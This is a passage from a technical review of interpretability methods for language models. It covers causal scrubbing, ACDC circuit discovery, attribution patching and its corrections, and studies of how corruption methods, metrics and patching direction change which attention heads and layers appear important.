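3. For each part that supposedly doesn't matter, use its activation on a random input.
4. Compute the output, repeat for many reference inputs, and compare the average performance with the intact model's.

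Redwood Research applied the test to a small transformer that decides whether a sequence of parentheses is balanced. The broadest claim was that three heads supply the important information. Two check that the sequence starts with an opening parenthesis and has as many opening as closing ones, and the third checks that no parenthesis closes before it opens. This claim preserved 93% of performance, where 100% is the model's normal loss and 0% is its loss with shuffled labels. Adding an account of how the first two heads get their information lowered the score to 88%. Adding one for the third head instead gave 84%, and adding both gave 72%. The added details were therefore partly wrong, although the test is also stricter for more detailed claims. Testing the most detailed claim involved mixing activations from up to 51 inputs in a single run.

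A high score doesn't prove that an explanation is correct. If two properties always occur together in the data, the test cannot show which of them a component detects. *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* (2023) tested the method on artificial graphs with a known structure. It found that a false hypothesis can also pass if the replacements improve the output on some inputs and worsen it on others, so that the average stays the same.

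Few researchers adopted causal scrubbing. One of its authors later suggested some reasons in a review under the post. One was that "it makes your explanations look bad", which he thought was because the explanations are unimpressive.

### ACDC

Causal scrubbing requires an explanation to test. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) automated the search for a circuit. Its algorithm, Automatic Circuit DisCovery (ACDC), treats the model as a graph, with attention heads and MLPs as nodes and the connections between them as edges. The researcher supplies prompts that show the behaviour, a corrupted version of each prompt, and a threshold τ.

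1. Start with the full graph G as the current circuit H.
2. Go to the output node and take one of the edges that lead into it.
3. Replace what this edge carries with its value on the corrupted prompt. Edges removed earlier stay corrupted too.
4. Measure how far the output distribution now is from the full model's. Remove the edge for good if

   D(G ‖ H without the edge) − D(G ‖ H) < τ,

   where D is the average KL divergence. Otherwise restore it.
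5. Repeat for the other incoming edges, then move back through the earlier nodes until none remain.

In effect, each step tests a very simple causal scrubbing hypothesis, in which a path either matters or doesn't.

Conmy and colleagues tested ACDC on circuits that researchers had already found by hand. In the Greater-Than task, GPT-2 small completes "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a two-digit number above 17. ACDC kept 68 of the model's roughly 32,000 edges, all of them in the manual circuit, and found all five of that circuit's component types. On the indirect object identification task, one run returned nine attention heads, all among the 26 that Wang and colleagues had found. That run took eight minutes on one GPU, but larger circuits sometimes took hours.

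The threshold had a large effect. Conmy and colleagues also studied a four-layer model without MLPs that fills in variable names in Python documentation:

| Circuit for the documentation task | Edges | KL divergence from the full model | Mean logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 1,377 | 0 | 0.48 |
| Found by hand | 37 | 1.1 | −1.6 |
| ACDC, τ = 0.095 | 34 | 1.2 | −1.7 |
| ACDC, τ = 0.005 | 258 | 0.33 | 0.58 |

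With the higher threshold, ACDC nearly reproduced the manual circuit. But both small circuits favour a wrong name on average, so neither can do the task alone. The lower threshold gave a circuit that can do the task, but it has more than seven times as many edges. The threshold limits only the damage from each removal, and this damage adds up over many removals. With τ = 0.095, the final divergence was over twelve times the threshold.

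ACDC can also miss redundant heads. If either of two heads is enough to produce the answer, ACDC discards the first one it tests and keeps the second, so the order of the search determines which one it finds. Conmy and colleagues built a toy model with this redundancy, and ACDC found only one of the two heads.

### Attribution patching

ACDC still needs a forward pass for every edge it tests. Nanda, in *Attribution Patching* (2023), proposed estimating the effects of all patches at once. Let m(a) be the metric, such as the logit difference, when one activation in the corrupted run has the value a. Patching in the clean value changes the metric by exactly m(a_clean) − m(a_corrupted). A first-order Taylor expansion replaces the curve m with its tangent at the corrupted value:

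m(a_clean) ≈ m(a_corrupted) + (a_clean − a_corrupted) · m′(a_corrupted).

Subtracting m(a_corrupted) from both sides gives the estimate:

patching effect ≈ (a_clean − a_corrupted) · m′(a_corrupted).

If the activation is a vector, m′ is the gradient, with one slope for each entry. Each entry's difference is multiplied by its slope, and the products are summed.

The estimate is accurate when the curve is nearly straight between the two values. For example, if m(a) = a + 0.1a², and the activation is 1 in the corrupted run and 1.2 in the clean run, the exact effect is 1.344 − 1.1 = 0.244. The slope at 1 is 1.2, so the estimate is 0.2 × 1.2 = 0.24.

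Now suppose the activation is a score s that sets how much attention a head pays to one word. The attention weight is 1/(1 + e^(−s)), which flattens out near 0 and 1, and the metric is four times the weight. If the score is −6 in the corrupted run and 2 in the clean run, the weight rises from 0.002 to 0.881 and the metric rises by 3.51. But the metric's slope at −6 is only 0.0099. Attribution patching multiplies that slope by the change in score and estimates a rise of 8 × 0.0099 = 0.08, which would make this activation look unimportant.

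In this invented case, noising would have avoided the error. The slope at the clean run is 0.42, which gives an estimate of −3.36, close to the true effect of −3.51. If the clean run were in the flat region instead, noising would fail and denoising might succeed.

Attribution patching is appealing because it is fast. Exact patching takes one forward pass per activation, while attribution patching takes two forward passes and one backward pass for all of them. A backward pass takes about as much compute as two forward passes, so the total is equivalent to about four forward passes. Patching each of GPT-2 XL's 1,200 heads at each position in a 100-token prompt would take 120,000 forward passes, and Nanda puts the speed-up at about 30,000 times. He calls the comparison somewhat unfair, because a researcher could first patch whole layers and then split up only the important ones.

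Nanda found that attribution patching approximates exact patching decently for small activations, such as head outputs, and badly for large ones, such as the whole residual stream. He recommended using it for exploration and then confirming the top results with exact patching. This check reveals components whose effects attribution patching overestimates, but not those it misses.

### Recovering the missed components

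Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, looked for these missed components in Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. The largest models have too many components to patch one by one. Kramár and colleagues count 2.7 billion combinations of neuron and position for a 1,024-token prompt in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. They compared methods by the computation needed to find and confirm the components with the largest true effects. Attribution patching did better than every alternative they tried, including patching random groups of components, but it still missed some important components for two reasons.

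The first is saturation, as in the example above. It mainly affects queries and keys, the vectors that determine attention. The improved method, AtP\*, calculates the new attention weights exactly and uses the gradient only to estimate how they affect the metric. In the example, the weight changes by 0.878 and each unit of weight adds 4 to the metric, so the estimate becomes 3.51, which is exact. For all queries and keys together, this correction takes less compute than two forward passes.

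The second problem is cancellation between direct and indirect effects. For example, a neuron might raise the metric by 5 directly and lower it by 4.5 through later layers, for a total effect of 0.5. If the gradient overstates the indirect part by 10%, the estimate is 5 − 4.95 = 0.05, a tenth of the true effect. AtP\* therefore repeats the backward pass once for each layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer, and averages the absolute estimates. When the blocked layer carries the −4.5, the estimate is 5, the direct effect.

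Kramár and colleagues highlight three neurons that this second correction recovered. In two of them, the direct effect was 5.35 and 12.2 times the total effect, which is strong evidence of cancellation. The third had no direct effect, so it needs another explanation. The correction helps less when researchers average over many prompts, because effects that cancel on one prompt often don't on another. For neurons in that setting, Kramár and colleagues recommend plain attribution patching.

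AtP\* can still miss important components. To limit this risk, Kramár and colleagues patch random groups of the components it ranked low and use the results to calculate how large a missed effect could be. They test how well AtP\* ranks components, but not how accurately it estimates the size of their effects.

### A second-order correction

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, argue that most of attribution patching's error comes from how the rest of the network responds to a patch, not from curvature at the patched component. The curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times that of the component, and the two were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.04). Corrections based on the component's own curvature led to errors above 750%.

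This doesn't refute the earlier diagnosis, because Kramár and colleagues found the worst errors in queries and keys, which feed directly into the softmax, whereas Zhang and Wang studied heads and neurons. Zhang and Wang left AtP\* out of their main comparison because it works on different units.

Their correction adds the next term of the Taylor expansion:

patching effect ≈ δ · g + ½ δᵀHδ.

Here δ is the difference between the two activations, g is the gradient, and H is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the gradient changes. A second backward pass computes the product Hδ without forming the whole matrix. For large differences, Zhang and Wang split δ into several steps and recalculate both terms at each step. In the saturated example, a single correction raises the estimate only from 0.08 to 0.39. Five steps give 3.68, close to the true value of 3.51.

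The published results also depend on the number of steps. The errors below are averages over the five components with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects:

| Model and task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, indirect objects | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, indirect objects | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
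| Pythia-410M, indirect objects | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, factual recall | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% |

On Pythia-410M, the one-step correction overshoots and more than doubles the error. Factual recall hardly improves, with errors of 32% to 64% remaining after five steps across the five models tested on it.

Zhang and Wang also propose a reliability score to show where a correction is worth computing. The score is the size of the second-order term divided by the size of the first-order estimate. On Pythia-410M, a cutoff of 0.3 flagged 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half, but it also flagged 40% of all components, and only 36% of those had errors that large. Computing the score already requires the second-order term, so it can save work only on the multi-step version of the correction.

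An error in attribution patching's estimate can change which heads a search includes in a circuit. In GPT-2, head 4.11, one of the previous token heads in Wang and colleagues' circuit, ranks 7th by exact patching but 27th by attribution patching, so a search that kept the top 20 heads would have left it out. The one-step correction moves it up to 12th.

### Choices made before the search

Wang and colleagues searched for their circuit by hand, so when a knockout had surprisingly little effect, they could change the ablation average or look for backup heads. An automated search runs without anyone looking at the individual steps, and it returns a circuit whether or not its settings suit the task.

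The choice of measure can exclude classes of components. When ACDC maximised the logit difference on indirect objects, it found no negative name movers at any threshold, because removing them improves the score. Some of the resulting circuits had logit differences above 15, compared with 4.11 for the full model on the same prompts. With KL divergence, ACDC found negative name movers, but only at a very low threshold. One such run kept 443 edges and included several heads that aren't in the manual circuit.

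Conmy and colleagues measured the combined effect of these settings. For each one, they varied the threshold and compared the share of the manual circuit's edges that ACDC found with the share of other edges it wrongly kept. The area under the resulting curve is 1 for perfect recovery and about 0.5 for guessing:

| Measure and replacement value | Python documentation | Greater-Than | Indirect objects |
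|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence, corrupted prompt | 0.98 | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| KL divergence, zero | 0.91 | 0.70 | 0.54 |
| Task's own measure, corrupted prompt | 0.97 | 0.46 | 0.59 |
| Task's own measure, zero | 0.93 | 0.49 | 0.45 |

The settings in the first row may not be a safe default, although Conmy and colleagues call KL divergence the least flawed measure they tried. The manual circuits are an uncertain standard, since the people who found them may have missed edges or included unnecessary ones. The correct circuit is known for certain only in two tiny transformers that the researchers compiled from written programs. In these, replacing activations with zeros recovered the circuit perfectly, while using corrupted activations scored only 0.68 and 0.20. Researchers studying a new behaviour have no known circuit to check their settings against.

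## The 2023 audit of corruption methods and metrics

Conmy and colleagues found that ACDC's results depended on the measure and the replacement values. Zhang and Nanda investigated how much such choices affect ordinary activation patching, which to their knowledge nobody had studied systematically before. They repeated experiments from earlier papers with different settings and compared the results. They released their paper in 2023 and published it at ICLR, a machine learning conference, in 2024.

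### What the study varied

Zhang and Nanda varied three choices:

- **Corruption.** They used either Gaussian-noise corruption, at the same strength as in causal tracing, or symmetric token replacement.
- **Measure.** They compared the probability of the correct answer with the normalised logit difference, and in some experiments also with KL divergence. For the noisy runs, they took the wrong answer from the replacement prompt.
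- **Layers.** They patched MLP layers either singly or in windows of neighbouring layers.

The experiments covered five tasks:

| Task | Model | Activations patched | Token replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual recall | GPT-2 XL (also GPT-2 large and GPT-J) | MLP layers | Another subject with the same number of tokens |
| Indirect objects | GPT-2 small | Attention heads | The other name in place of the repeated one |
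| Greater-Than | GPT-2 small | Attention heads | 01 in place of the start year's last two digits |
| Python documentation | Four-layer model without MLPs | Attention heads, at each position | A random word in place of the variable name to be predicted |
| Arithmetic | GPT-J | Single MLP layers | Two random numbers in place of those in the question |

For factual recall, Zhang and Nanda built 145 prompt pairs from the datasets of Meng and colleagues. One pair is "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of" (baseball) and "Don Shula professionally plays the sport of" (football). Each prompt served once as the clean prompt and once as the corrupted one. GPT-2 XL gave the correct answers an average probability of 49.0%, compared with 27.0% on the 1,000 prompts in the original causal tracing study.

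Zhang and Nanda used 500 prompts for the indirect object identification task. In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", replacing the second "John" with "Mary" changes the correct answer from "Mary" to "John". When they corrupted the prompt with noise instead, they also altered only the second "John". They patched each attention head's output at all positions and counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the mean across all heads.

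This rule avoids judging plots by eye, but its cutoff depends on the effects themselves. A few very large effects can raise the standard deviation enough to leave a moderately important head below the cutoff.

### Noise and replacement give different maps

To study factual recall, Zhang and Nanda patched windows of five MLP layers at the last token of the subject. When they corrupted the prompt with noise, the patching effect peaked clearly around layer 16, as in the original study. When they replaced tokens instead, the peak nearly disappeared, whether they measured probability or logit difference. Across window sizes, the peak was two to five times as high with noise as with token replacement. They found the same contrast in GPT-2 large.

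Meng and colleagues had relied on this peak to locate factual recall in the middle layers. Zhang and Nanda's experiment does not show which corruption method gives the more accurate location, and they do not claim that the peak is an illusion. The two corruptions also remove different information, as in Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' test with numbers. MLPs that help the model recognise Honus Wagner as a sports figure could have a large effect when noise corrupts his name, but little effect when Don Shula, another sports figure, replaces him.

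Adding noise doesn't always localize effects more sharply than other corruption methods. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) repeated causal tracing in GPT-2 XL but replaced the subject's embeddings with a constant vector, trained so that restoring clean activations would recover as much of the answer's probability as possible. When five attention layers were restored at the last token of the prompt, the best window recovered 42.6% of the lost probability, compared with 20.2% with noise. Windows centred on layers 15 to 23 recovered only 1.7% on average, compared with 7.0% with noise. The training favours high values for every window, so it doesn't explain why the middle layers scored lower.

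For indirect objects, the corruption method and the measure both changed which heads Zhang and Nanda detected:

| Corruption | Measure | Heads that help | Heads that hurt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement | Logit difference | 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 9.9 | 10.7, 11.10 |
| Replacement | Probability | 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 9.9 | 10.7 |
| Replacement | KL divergence | 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 9.9 | 10.7, 11.10 |
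| Noise | Logit difference | 3.0, 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 9.9 | 10.7, 11.10 |
| Noise | Probability | 3.0, 5.5, 7.9, 8.6 | 0.10, 10.7, 11.10 |
| Noise | KL divergence | 5.5, 7.9, 8.6 | 0.10, 10.7, 11.10 |

All six combinations of corruption method and metric detect heads 5.5, 7.9, 8.6 and 10.7, and only some detect five others. All nine detected heads belong to the 26-head circuit that Wang and colleagues had found. None of the combinations detects the circuit's other 17 heads, which include the name movers 9.6 and 10.0. Zhang and Nanda conclude that finding the full circuit took path patching and extensive manual inspection.

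In the Greater-Than task, the maps made with noise were too noisy to show a clear location. Zhang and Nanda describe the heads found by the two corruptions as mostly disjoint, but their results show more overlap when measured by logit difference. By that metric, replacement and noise each detected five helpful heads, and three (7.10, 9.1 and 10.4) were the same. Noise gave inconsistent results for head 6.1, which seemed to hurt the model when measured by logit difference but help it when measured by probability and KL divergence.

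The Python task gave a more reassuring result. Heads 3.0 and 3.6, which an earlier study had found to move the answer to the end of the prompt, appeared with every combination of corruption and measure, usually with the largest effects. Many other heads also appeared with noise and logit difference, but none did with noise and probability.

To test arithmetic, Zhang and Nanda gave GPT-J two solved problems followed by an unsolved one and patched single MLP layers at the last token. The effects for addition and subtraction were up to four times as concentrated with token replacement as with noise. For multiplication, the two corruption methods gave nearly the same pattern of effects across layers. They could not predict from the task which method would give more concentrated effects.

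### Does noise disrupt the model?

Zhang and Nanda suspected that these differences arise partly because noise puts the model off distribution, so that its components no longer work as they normally do. To look for signs of this, they examined attention heads in the indirect-object circuit whose roles Wang and colleagues had described.

Head 0.10 normally attends from the second "John" to the first, which helps with the task. Adding noise largely removed this attention, and restoring the head's clean output appeared to make the model worse. The head is in the first layer, so it receives the noisy embedding directly.

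On clean prompts, the name movers placed an average of 0.58 of their attention on "Mary". With replacement, they behaved the same way, but with the two names' roles swapped. With noise, they placed 0.26 on "Mary" and 0.21 on the first "John". Zhang and Nanda take this as a sign that noise disrupts the heads as well as removing information.

However, a model that is working normally might also split its attention. If the second name is unreadable, the input doesn't indicate which name is repeated, so the model has no basis for favoring either. An ordinary sentence with three different names might produce the same pattern.

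A restoration experiment gives better evidence of disruption. The output of the S-inhibition heads keeps the name movers from attending to the wrong name. If noise only removed this information, restoring these heads' clean values should repair the answer. When Zhang and Nanda restored them, the normalised logit difference rose to 1.04 with replacement, where 1 is full recovery, but only to 0.49 with noise. With noise, the name movers' attention also did not return to normal. They speculate that other corrupted information still reaches the name movers and interferes with them.

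The 2023 audit describes its evidence as tentative, since it comes from a few heads in one small model. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) looked for the same problem in three other ways of changing activations, including adding the average difference between two groups of inputs. All three produced activations further from the distribution of normal activations than normal activations are from one another.

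Grant and colleagues also prove that patching can produce unrealistic activations even when every value comes from a real run. Suppose a model's normal activations are pairs of numbers that fill a circle of radius 1 centred on (0, 0). Both (1, 0) and (0, 1) are on its edge. Patching the second number of (0, 1) into (1, 0) gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle because it is √2 from the centre. So although token replacement makes the corrupted run realistic, the patched run can still be unrealistic.

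Grant and colleagues consider an unusual activation harmless for many claims if later layers ignore the unusual part. It becomes harmful if it triggers computations the model never uses on real inputs, because the patch could then produce the expected answer for the wrong reason.

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested whether the two cases can be told apart. They added hidden pathways to four language models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. The pathways were inactive on all the test prompts, but some interventions activated them. Switching the pathways off showed which successful interventions had depended on them. On a task about gendered pronouns, measures of how far an activation was from its nearest normal neighbours identified these interventions worse than chance, scoring between 0.21 and 0.46, where guessing gives 0.5.

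In GPT-2 and Pythia models without added pathways, at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on neurons working outside their normal range. The check does not detect unusual combinations of normal values. Liu and Chen did not test noise on embeddings, so their results neither confirm nor rule out the suspicion about causal tracing. The results do show that an intervention's distance from normal activations is a poor guide to whether it is misleading.

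### How the measure changes the result

Measuring a patch's effect by probability can hide components that make the model worse, because a probability cannot fall below zero. When the indirect-object prompts were corrupted by replacement, the model gave "Mary" an average probability of 0.03. The effect of a patch is the new probability minus 0.03, so no head could have an effect below −0.03.

The mean effect over all heads was 0.003, with a standard deviation of 0.015. To count as harmful, a head had to score below

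0.003 − 2 × 0.015 = −0.027.

For the probability metric to detect a negative effect, patching a head had to lower the probability of "Mary" from 0.03 to below 0.003. Patching head 11.10, one of the two negative name movers, had an effect of −0.022, which removed nearly three quarters of that probability but missed the cutoff. Logit difference has no lower bound, and it did detect this head.

Whether probability can detect the negative name movers depends on how much probability the corruption leaves on the correct answer. Noise left "Mary" with a probability of 0.13, which was enough to detect both heads. When Zhang and Nanda instead replaced all the names with three unrelated ones, only 0.0005 remained, and probability could no longer detect either head, although logit difference still could.

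Probability also affected where facts seemed to be processed. Zhang and Nanda patched windows of five MLP layers at every token of the subject and added up the effects over all layers. They then divided the total at the last subject token by the total at the middle ones:

| Corruption | Ratio by probability | Ratio by logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |

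The last token of the subject was clearly more important than the middle tokens when effects were measured by probability, as Meng and colleagues had concluded. When effects were measured by logit difference, the last token's advantage was small with replacement corruption, and the middle tokens had the larger total effect with noise. The choice of metric had a similar influence in GPT-J.

The shape of the softmax function could explain why probability exaggerates the contrast. In a hypothetical example with two possible answers, a logit difference of −4 gives the right answer a probability of 0.018. A patch that adds 2 to the logit difference raises the probability to 0.119, and one that adds 4 raises it to 0.5. The second patch has twice the effect on logit difference but almost five times the effect on probability.

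An extreme case comes from a measure that Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan had devised for arithmetic:

½ × [ (P_patched(right) − P_corrupted(right)) / P_corrupted(right) + (P_corrupted(wrong) − P_patched(wrong)) / P_patched(wrong) ].

Zhang and Nanda reproduced the very sharp peak that this measure gives with replacement. They found that the first fraction usually dominates because its denominator is tiny. A patch that raises the right answer's probability from 0.001 to 0.051 makes that fraction 50, but one that raises it from 0.100 to 0.150 makes it only 0.5, although both patches add five percentage points. The effect was much smaller with noise, which usually leaves the right answer with a fair amount of probability.

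Zhang and Nanda have another reason to prefer the logit difference. A head that raises the logits of all names equally helps the model produce a name but not choose between "Mary" and "John". Subtracting one name's logit from the other's cancels this head's contribution, whereas measuring only the probability or logit of "Mary" could make the head look like part of the circuit.

Probabilities still have some advantages over logits. *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024), a study of how language models answer multiple-choice questions, reports patching effects in both. Probabilities make it easier to compare models whose logits have different scales, and they show whether a change is specific to the answer or affects the whole vocabulary. The second advantage is mainly over single logits, since a logit difference also removes any change shared by all tokens.

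### Single layers and windows

Zhang and Nanda tested what is gained by restoring a window of neighbouring layers together, as Meng and colleagues had done. They patched each layer separately and summed the effects across each window, for example layers 2 to 6 for a window of five centred on layer 4. They then compared the highest sum in the middle layers with the highest effect from restoring a whole window together.

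With noise as the corruption and probability as the measure, as in the original study, patching a window of layers together gave a higher peak than summing the effects of patching each layer alone. The ratio was 1.40 for windows of three layers, 1.75 for five and 1.59 for ten. Across all combinations of corruption, measure and window size, the joint peak was typically at least 20% higher than the summed one. Patching single layers produced at most a weak peak in the middle layers. Patching windows therefore amplifies a concentration that is hardly visible in single layers.

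Zhang and Nanda suggest two ways this could happen. If only layer 15 is restored, layer 16 still processes a partly corrupted vector and adds a corrupted result. Restoring both layers prevents this. The layers may also together carry out a computation that none of them can do alone.

Measuring effects by probability could add to the excess. In the two-answer example, two patches that each add 2 to the logit difference each raise the probability by 0.101, for a sum of 0.202. Together they add 4 and raise it by 0.482, or 2.4 times the sum, even though neither patch influences the other. The use of probability cannot explain all of the excess, because Zhang and Nanda also compared windows with sums by logit difference.

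Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, describe the gap mathematically. For two components,

joint effect = effect of A + effect of B + interaction between A and B.

With more components, every group of two or more contributes its own interaction term. A window of five layers has 26 of these terms, and a window of ten has 1,013. Single-layer experiments cannot measure any of them. By this formula, a joint peak of 1.75 times the sum means that about 43% of the window's effect comes from interactions, if both peaks are at the same layer.

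### Recommendations and exceptions

Zhang and Nanda recommend symmetric token replacement whenever possible, but accept noise if the tokens do not line up or no similar tokens exist. This exception can cover many cases. Li and Janson point out that researchers have mostly used replacement on simple tasks, where pairs are easy to construct. Each new task needs its own pairs, and more general behaviours may have no suitable ones.

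Zhang and Nanda tested only text, but the exception could also cover much work on images, where an input may have no obvious counterpart. *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies noise of three standard deviations to all the visual tokens and uses logit difference as the measure. *What Do VLMs NOTICE?* (2024) shows that meaningful swaps can still be possible with images. It pairs pictures of faces, for example, with counterparts that show an opposing emotion.

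Zhang and Nanda recommend logit difference as the metric and generally advise against probability. They also consider KL divergence reasonable for finding circuits, but one of their experiments suggests some caution. When they corrupted the first two names in the indirect-object prompts, KL divergence and probability missed both negative name movers with either corruption method, and only logit difference detected them.

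The 2023 audit advises patching single layers first and using windows of adjacent layers only if the single layers have small effects. A result from a window applies to the window as a whole, not to the layer at its centre.

Zhang and Nanda's last recommendation is to try corrupting different tokens. In the main indirect-object experiment, they changed the second "John" and missed at least two of the three name movers with every method. They then kept that token and replaced the first two names with random ones, as in "When Anna and Peter went to the store, John gave a drink to". With logit difference as the metric, they detected all three name movers and both negative name movers, but no S-inhibition heads.

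The two results fit the roles that Wang and colleagues had assigned to these heads. The new prompt no longer contains "Mary", so restoring the S-inhibition heads can redirect the model's attention only to "Anna" or "Peter", whereas restoring a name mover brings back "Mary" directly. Changing the second "John" leaves both names in place but alters which one is repeated, which is the information the S-inhibition heads carry. Each corruption used alone would therefore have revealed a different half of the mechanism.

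### Limits of the audit

All the models in the study generate text from left to right, and the largest has 6 billion parameters. Zhang and Nanda left other architectures and larger models to later work. The tasks have short prompts with one clear answer, which makes replacement and logit difference easy to apply. The study cannot show how well the recommendations work for behaviours without a single right answer.

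Zhang and Nanda judged detections against the indirect-object circuit, a standard that favours some methods over others. Wang and colleagues had found that circuit by replacing names and measuring the logit difference, which are the choices Zhang and Nanda recommend. The earlier Greater-Than study by Hanna, Liu and Variengien had also replaced the digits with 01, so it is not surprising that replacement reproduced its heads better than noise did. Agreement with these circuits is therefore some evidence for the recommended methods, but not independent evidence. For factual recall, Zhang and Nanda did not treat the original hypothesis as the truth, so they could show that the methods disagree but not which one is right.

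They also tested patching in only one direction, from the clean run into the corrupted one. Vaidyanathan and colleagues later ranked GPT-2 small's attention heads by their effects in each direction. When the corrupted prompt swapped the names in the indirect-object sentence, the two rankings correlated at 0.919. With three unrelated names, the correlation was 0.509, and in GPT-2 medium it fell to 0.15. Direction therefore matters less when the prompts are closely matched, which is another argument for symmetric replacement. With other prompts, a researcher has to know what each direction measures. Heimersheim and Nanda addressed this question in their 2024 guide.

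## The 2024 guide to interpreting patching results

Heimersheim and Nanda wrote their guide as practical advice for researchers who already know the technique. They describe the forum version as a write-up of their "experience and opinions". In July 2023 they had shared an earlier version with participants in MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. They make most of their arguments with small invented circuits, and a reader can check these arguments by hand. The only real data is a plot from GPT-2 medium that compares measures. Their advice on measures rests more on their own judgement, though Zhang and Nanda's experiments support much of it.

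### Finding a circuit and testing it

Heimersheim and Nanda distinguish two uses of patching. In exploratory patching, the researcher patches one component at a time across the model to form a hypothesis about which parts handle a task. In confirmatory patching, the researcher patches many components at once to test whether a proposed circuit includes every component needed for the task. Causal scrubbing is an example.

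For exploration, the guide recommends corrupted prompts that differ from the clean prompt in only one respect, because an effect then shows what a component responds to. Narrow changes also offset a weakness of each patching direction. Denoising often misses components because a single restored activation has to work with corrupted values everywhere else, and a narrow change leaves more of the corrupted run intact. Noising often flags a great many components, since damage at any point can spoil the answer. With a narrow change, fewer components carry a damaging value.

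To confirm a circuit, they recommend using corrupted prompts that vary everything the circuit supposedly handles. The researcher noises all the components outside the circuit and checks that the behaviour survives. If every corrupted prompt still repeated a name, the outside components could carry the information that a name is repeated, and a circuit that doesn't detect the repetition could pass. Wang and colleagues had this problem in an early version of their work.

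### AND and OR circuits

Denoising tests whether the patched activations are sufficient to restore a behaviour, and noising tests whether they are necessary to maintain it. To show that the two tests can give different results, Heimersheim and Nanda imagine components A and B that feed into C, where only C connects to the output. In the tables below, 1 is a component's value in the clean run and 0 is its value in the corrupted run.

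In an AND circuit, C is 1 only if A and B are both 1:

| Patched component | Denoising (A and B start at 0) | Noising (A and B start at 1) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 AND 0 = 0, no change | 0 AND 1 = 0, behaviour breaks |
| B | 0 AND 1 = 0, no change | 1 AND 0 = 0, behaviour breaks |
| C | C becomes 1, behaviour returns | C becomes 0, behaviour breaks |
| Components found | C | A, B and C |

In an OR circuit, C is 1 if at least one of them is 1:

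| Patched component | Denoising (A and B start at 0) | Noising (A and B start at 1) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 OR 0 = 1, behaviour returns | 0 OR 1 = 1, no change |
| B | 0 OR 1 = 1, behaviour returns | 1 OR 0 = 1, no change |
| C | C becomes 1, behaviour returns | C becomes 0, behaviour breaks |
| Components found | A, B and C | C |

The guide's entry for noising the OR circuit ends with "Denoising found only one of the circuit components". This should say "Noising", because the calculation shows that noising finds only C. The guide's conclusion that denoising works better for OR circuits is correct.

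In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) prove the same result, that noising recovers complete AND gates but not complete OR gates, and denoising does the reverse. They add a third type, the ADDER gate, in which C is the sum of A and B. Changing either input changes the sum, so both directions find it. They therefore search in both directions and assign connections found only by noising to AND gates, those found only by denoising to OR gates, and those found by both to ADDER gates. The two searches must be equally strict, because if one keeps more connections than the other, some ADDER connections are misclassified.

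Both patterns appear in the indirect-object circuit. Vaidyanathan and colleagues patched GPT-2 small's heads using corrupted prompts with three unrelated names. Restoring name mover 9.9 raised the logit difference by 2.575, the largest effect of any head, but corrupting it in the clean run lowered the difference by only 0.294. This resembles an OR circuit, in which other heads still supply the name. The nine duplicate token, induction and previous token heads behave like parts of an AND circuit. All nine rank among the top 26 heads by effect when corrupted, but restoring any one of them alone has almost no effect.

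Backup heads fit the OR-gate picture less well, although Heimersheim and Nanda suggest thinking of them this way. In *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, Mueller (2024) distinguishes two kinds of redundancy. In the first, two rocks hit a bottle at the same time, and either would have been enough to break it. In the second, one rock breaks the bottle before the other arrives, but the later rock would have broken it if the first had missed. Backup heads are like the later rock. Mueller notes that nobody had yet demonstrated the simultaneous kind in a large language model, where several contributions to the same output usually add up.

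The difference matters because patching in both directions can miss a true backup. If a head is inactive in the clean run, patching in its clean value can't restore the answer, and corrupting it removes nothing. Head 10.2 is close to this case. Vaidyanathan and colleagues report that it has an effect of 0.05 by noising and about 0.12 by denoising. When the name movers are also corrupted, its noising effect rises to 0.31.

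Heimersheim and Nanda expect the main component to stay visible even when a backup compensates for it, because an earlier study found that backups replace only about 70% of the lost effect. That figure can't be assumed to hold in general, since the logit difference fell by only 5% when Wang and colleagues knocked out all three name movers.

### The "Nobel Peace Prize" circuit

A component can restore a behaviour without being most of the circuit. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with an invented model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" in two steps:

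1. An attention head in the first layer copies the embedding of "Nobel" to the position of "Peace".
2. A neuron in the next layer responds to the combination of "Nobel" and "Peace" and raises the logit of "Prize".

The corrupted prompt consists of two random words. Noising finds the whole circuit: the two embeddings, the head and the neuron. Denoising only the head or one of the embeddings has no effect, because the neuron needs both words. Denoising the neuron alone restores "Prize".

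The neuron's stored value comes from the clean run, in which the head had already passed on "Nobel". Copying that value into the corrupted run brings in the result of all the earlier steps, so the head doesn't need to be patched too. The same applies to any late component in a real model, which is one reason a strong effect in a late layer doesn't show that the computation happened there.

Heimersheim and Nanda conclude that successful denoising identifies a cross-section of the circuit, meaning a set of components that together cut every route from the input to the output. In the example, the neuron is a cross-section by itself. If a circuit has two parallel branches, restoring one component in each can be enough.

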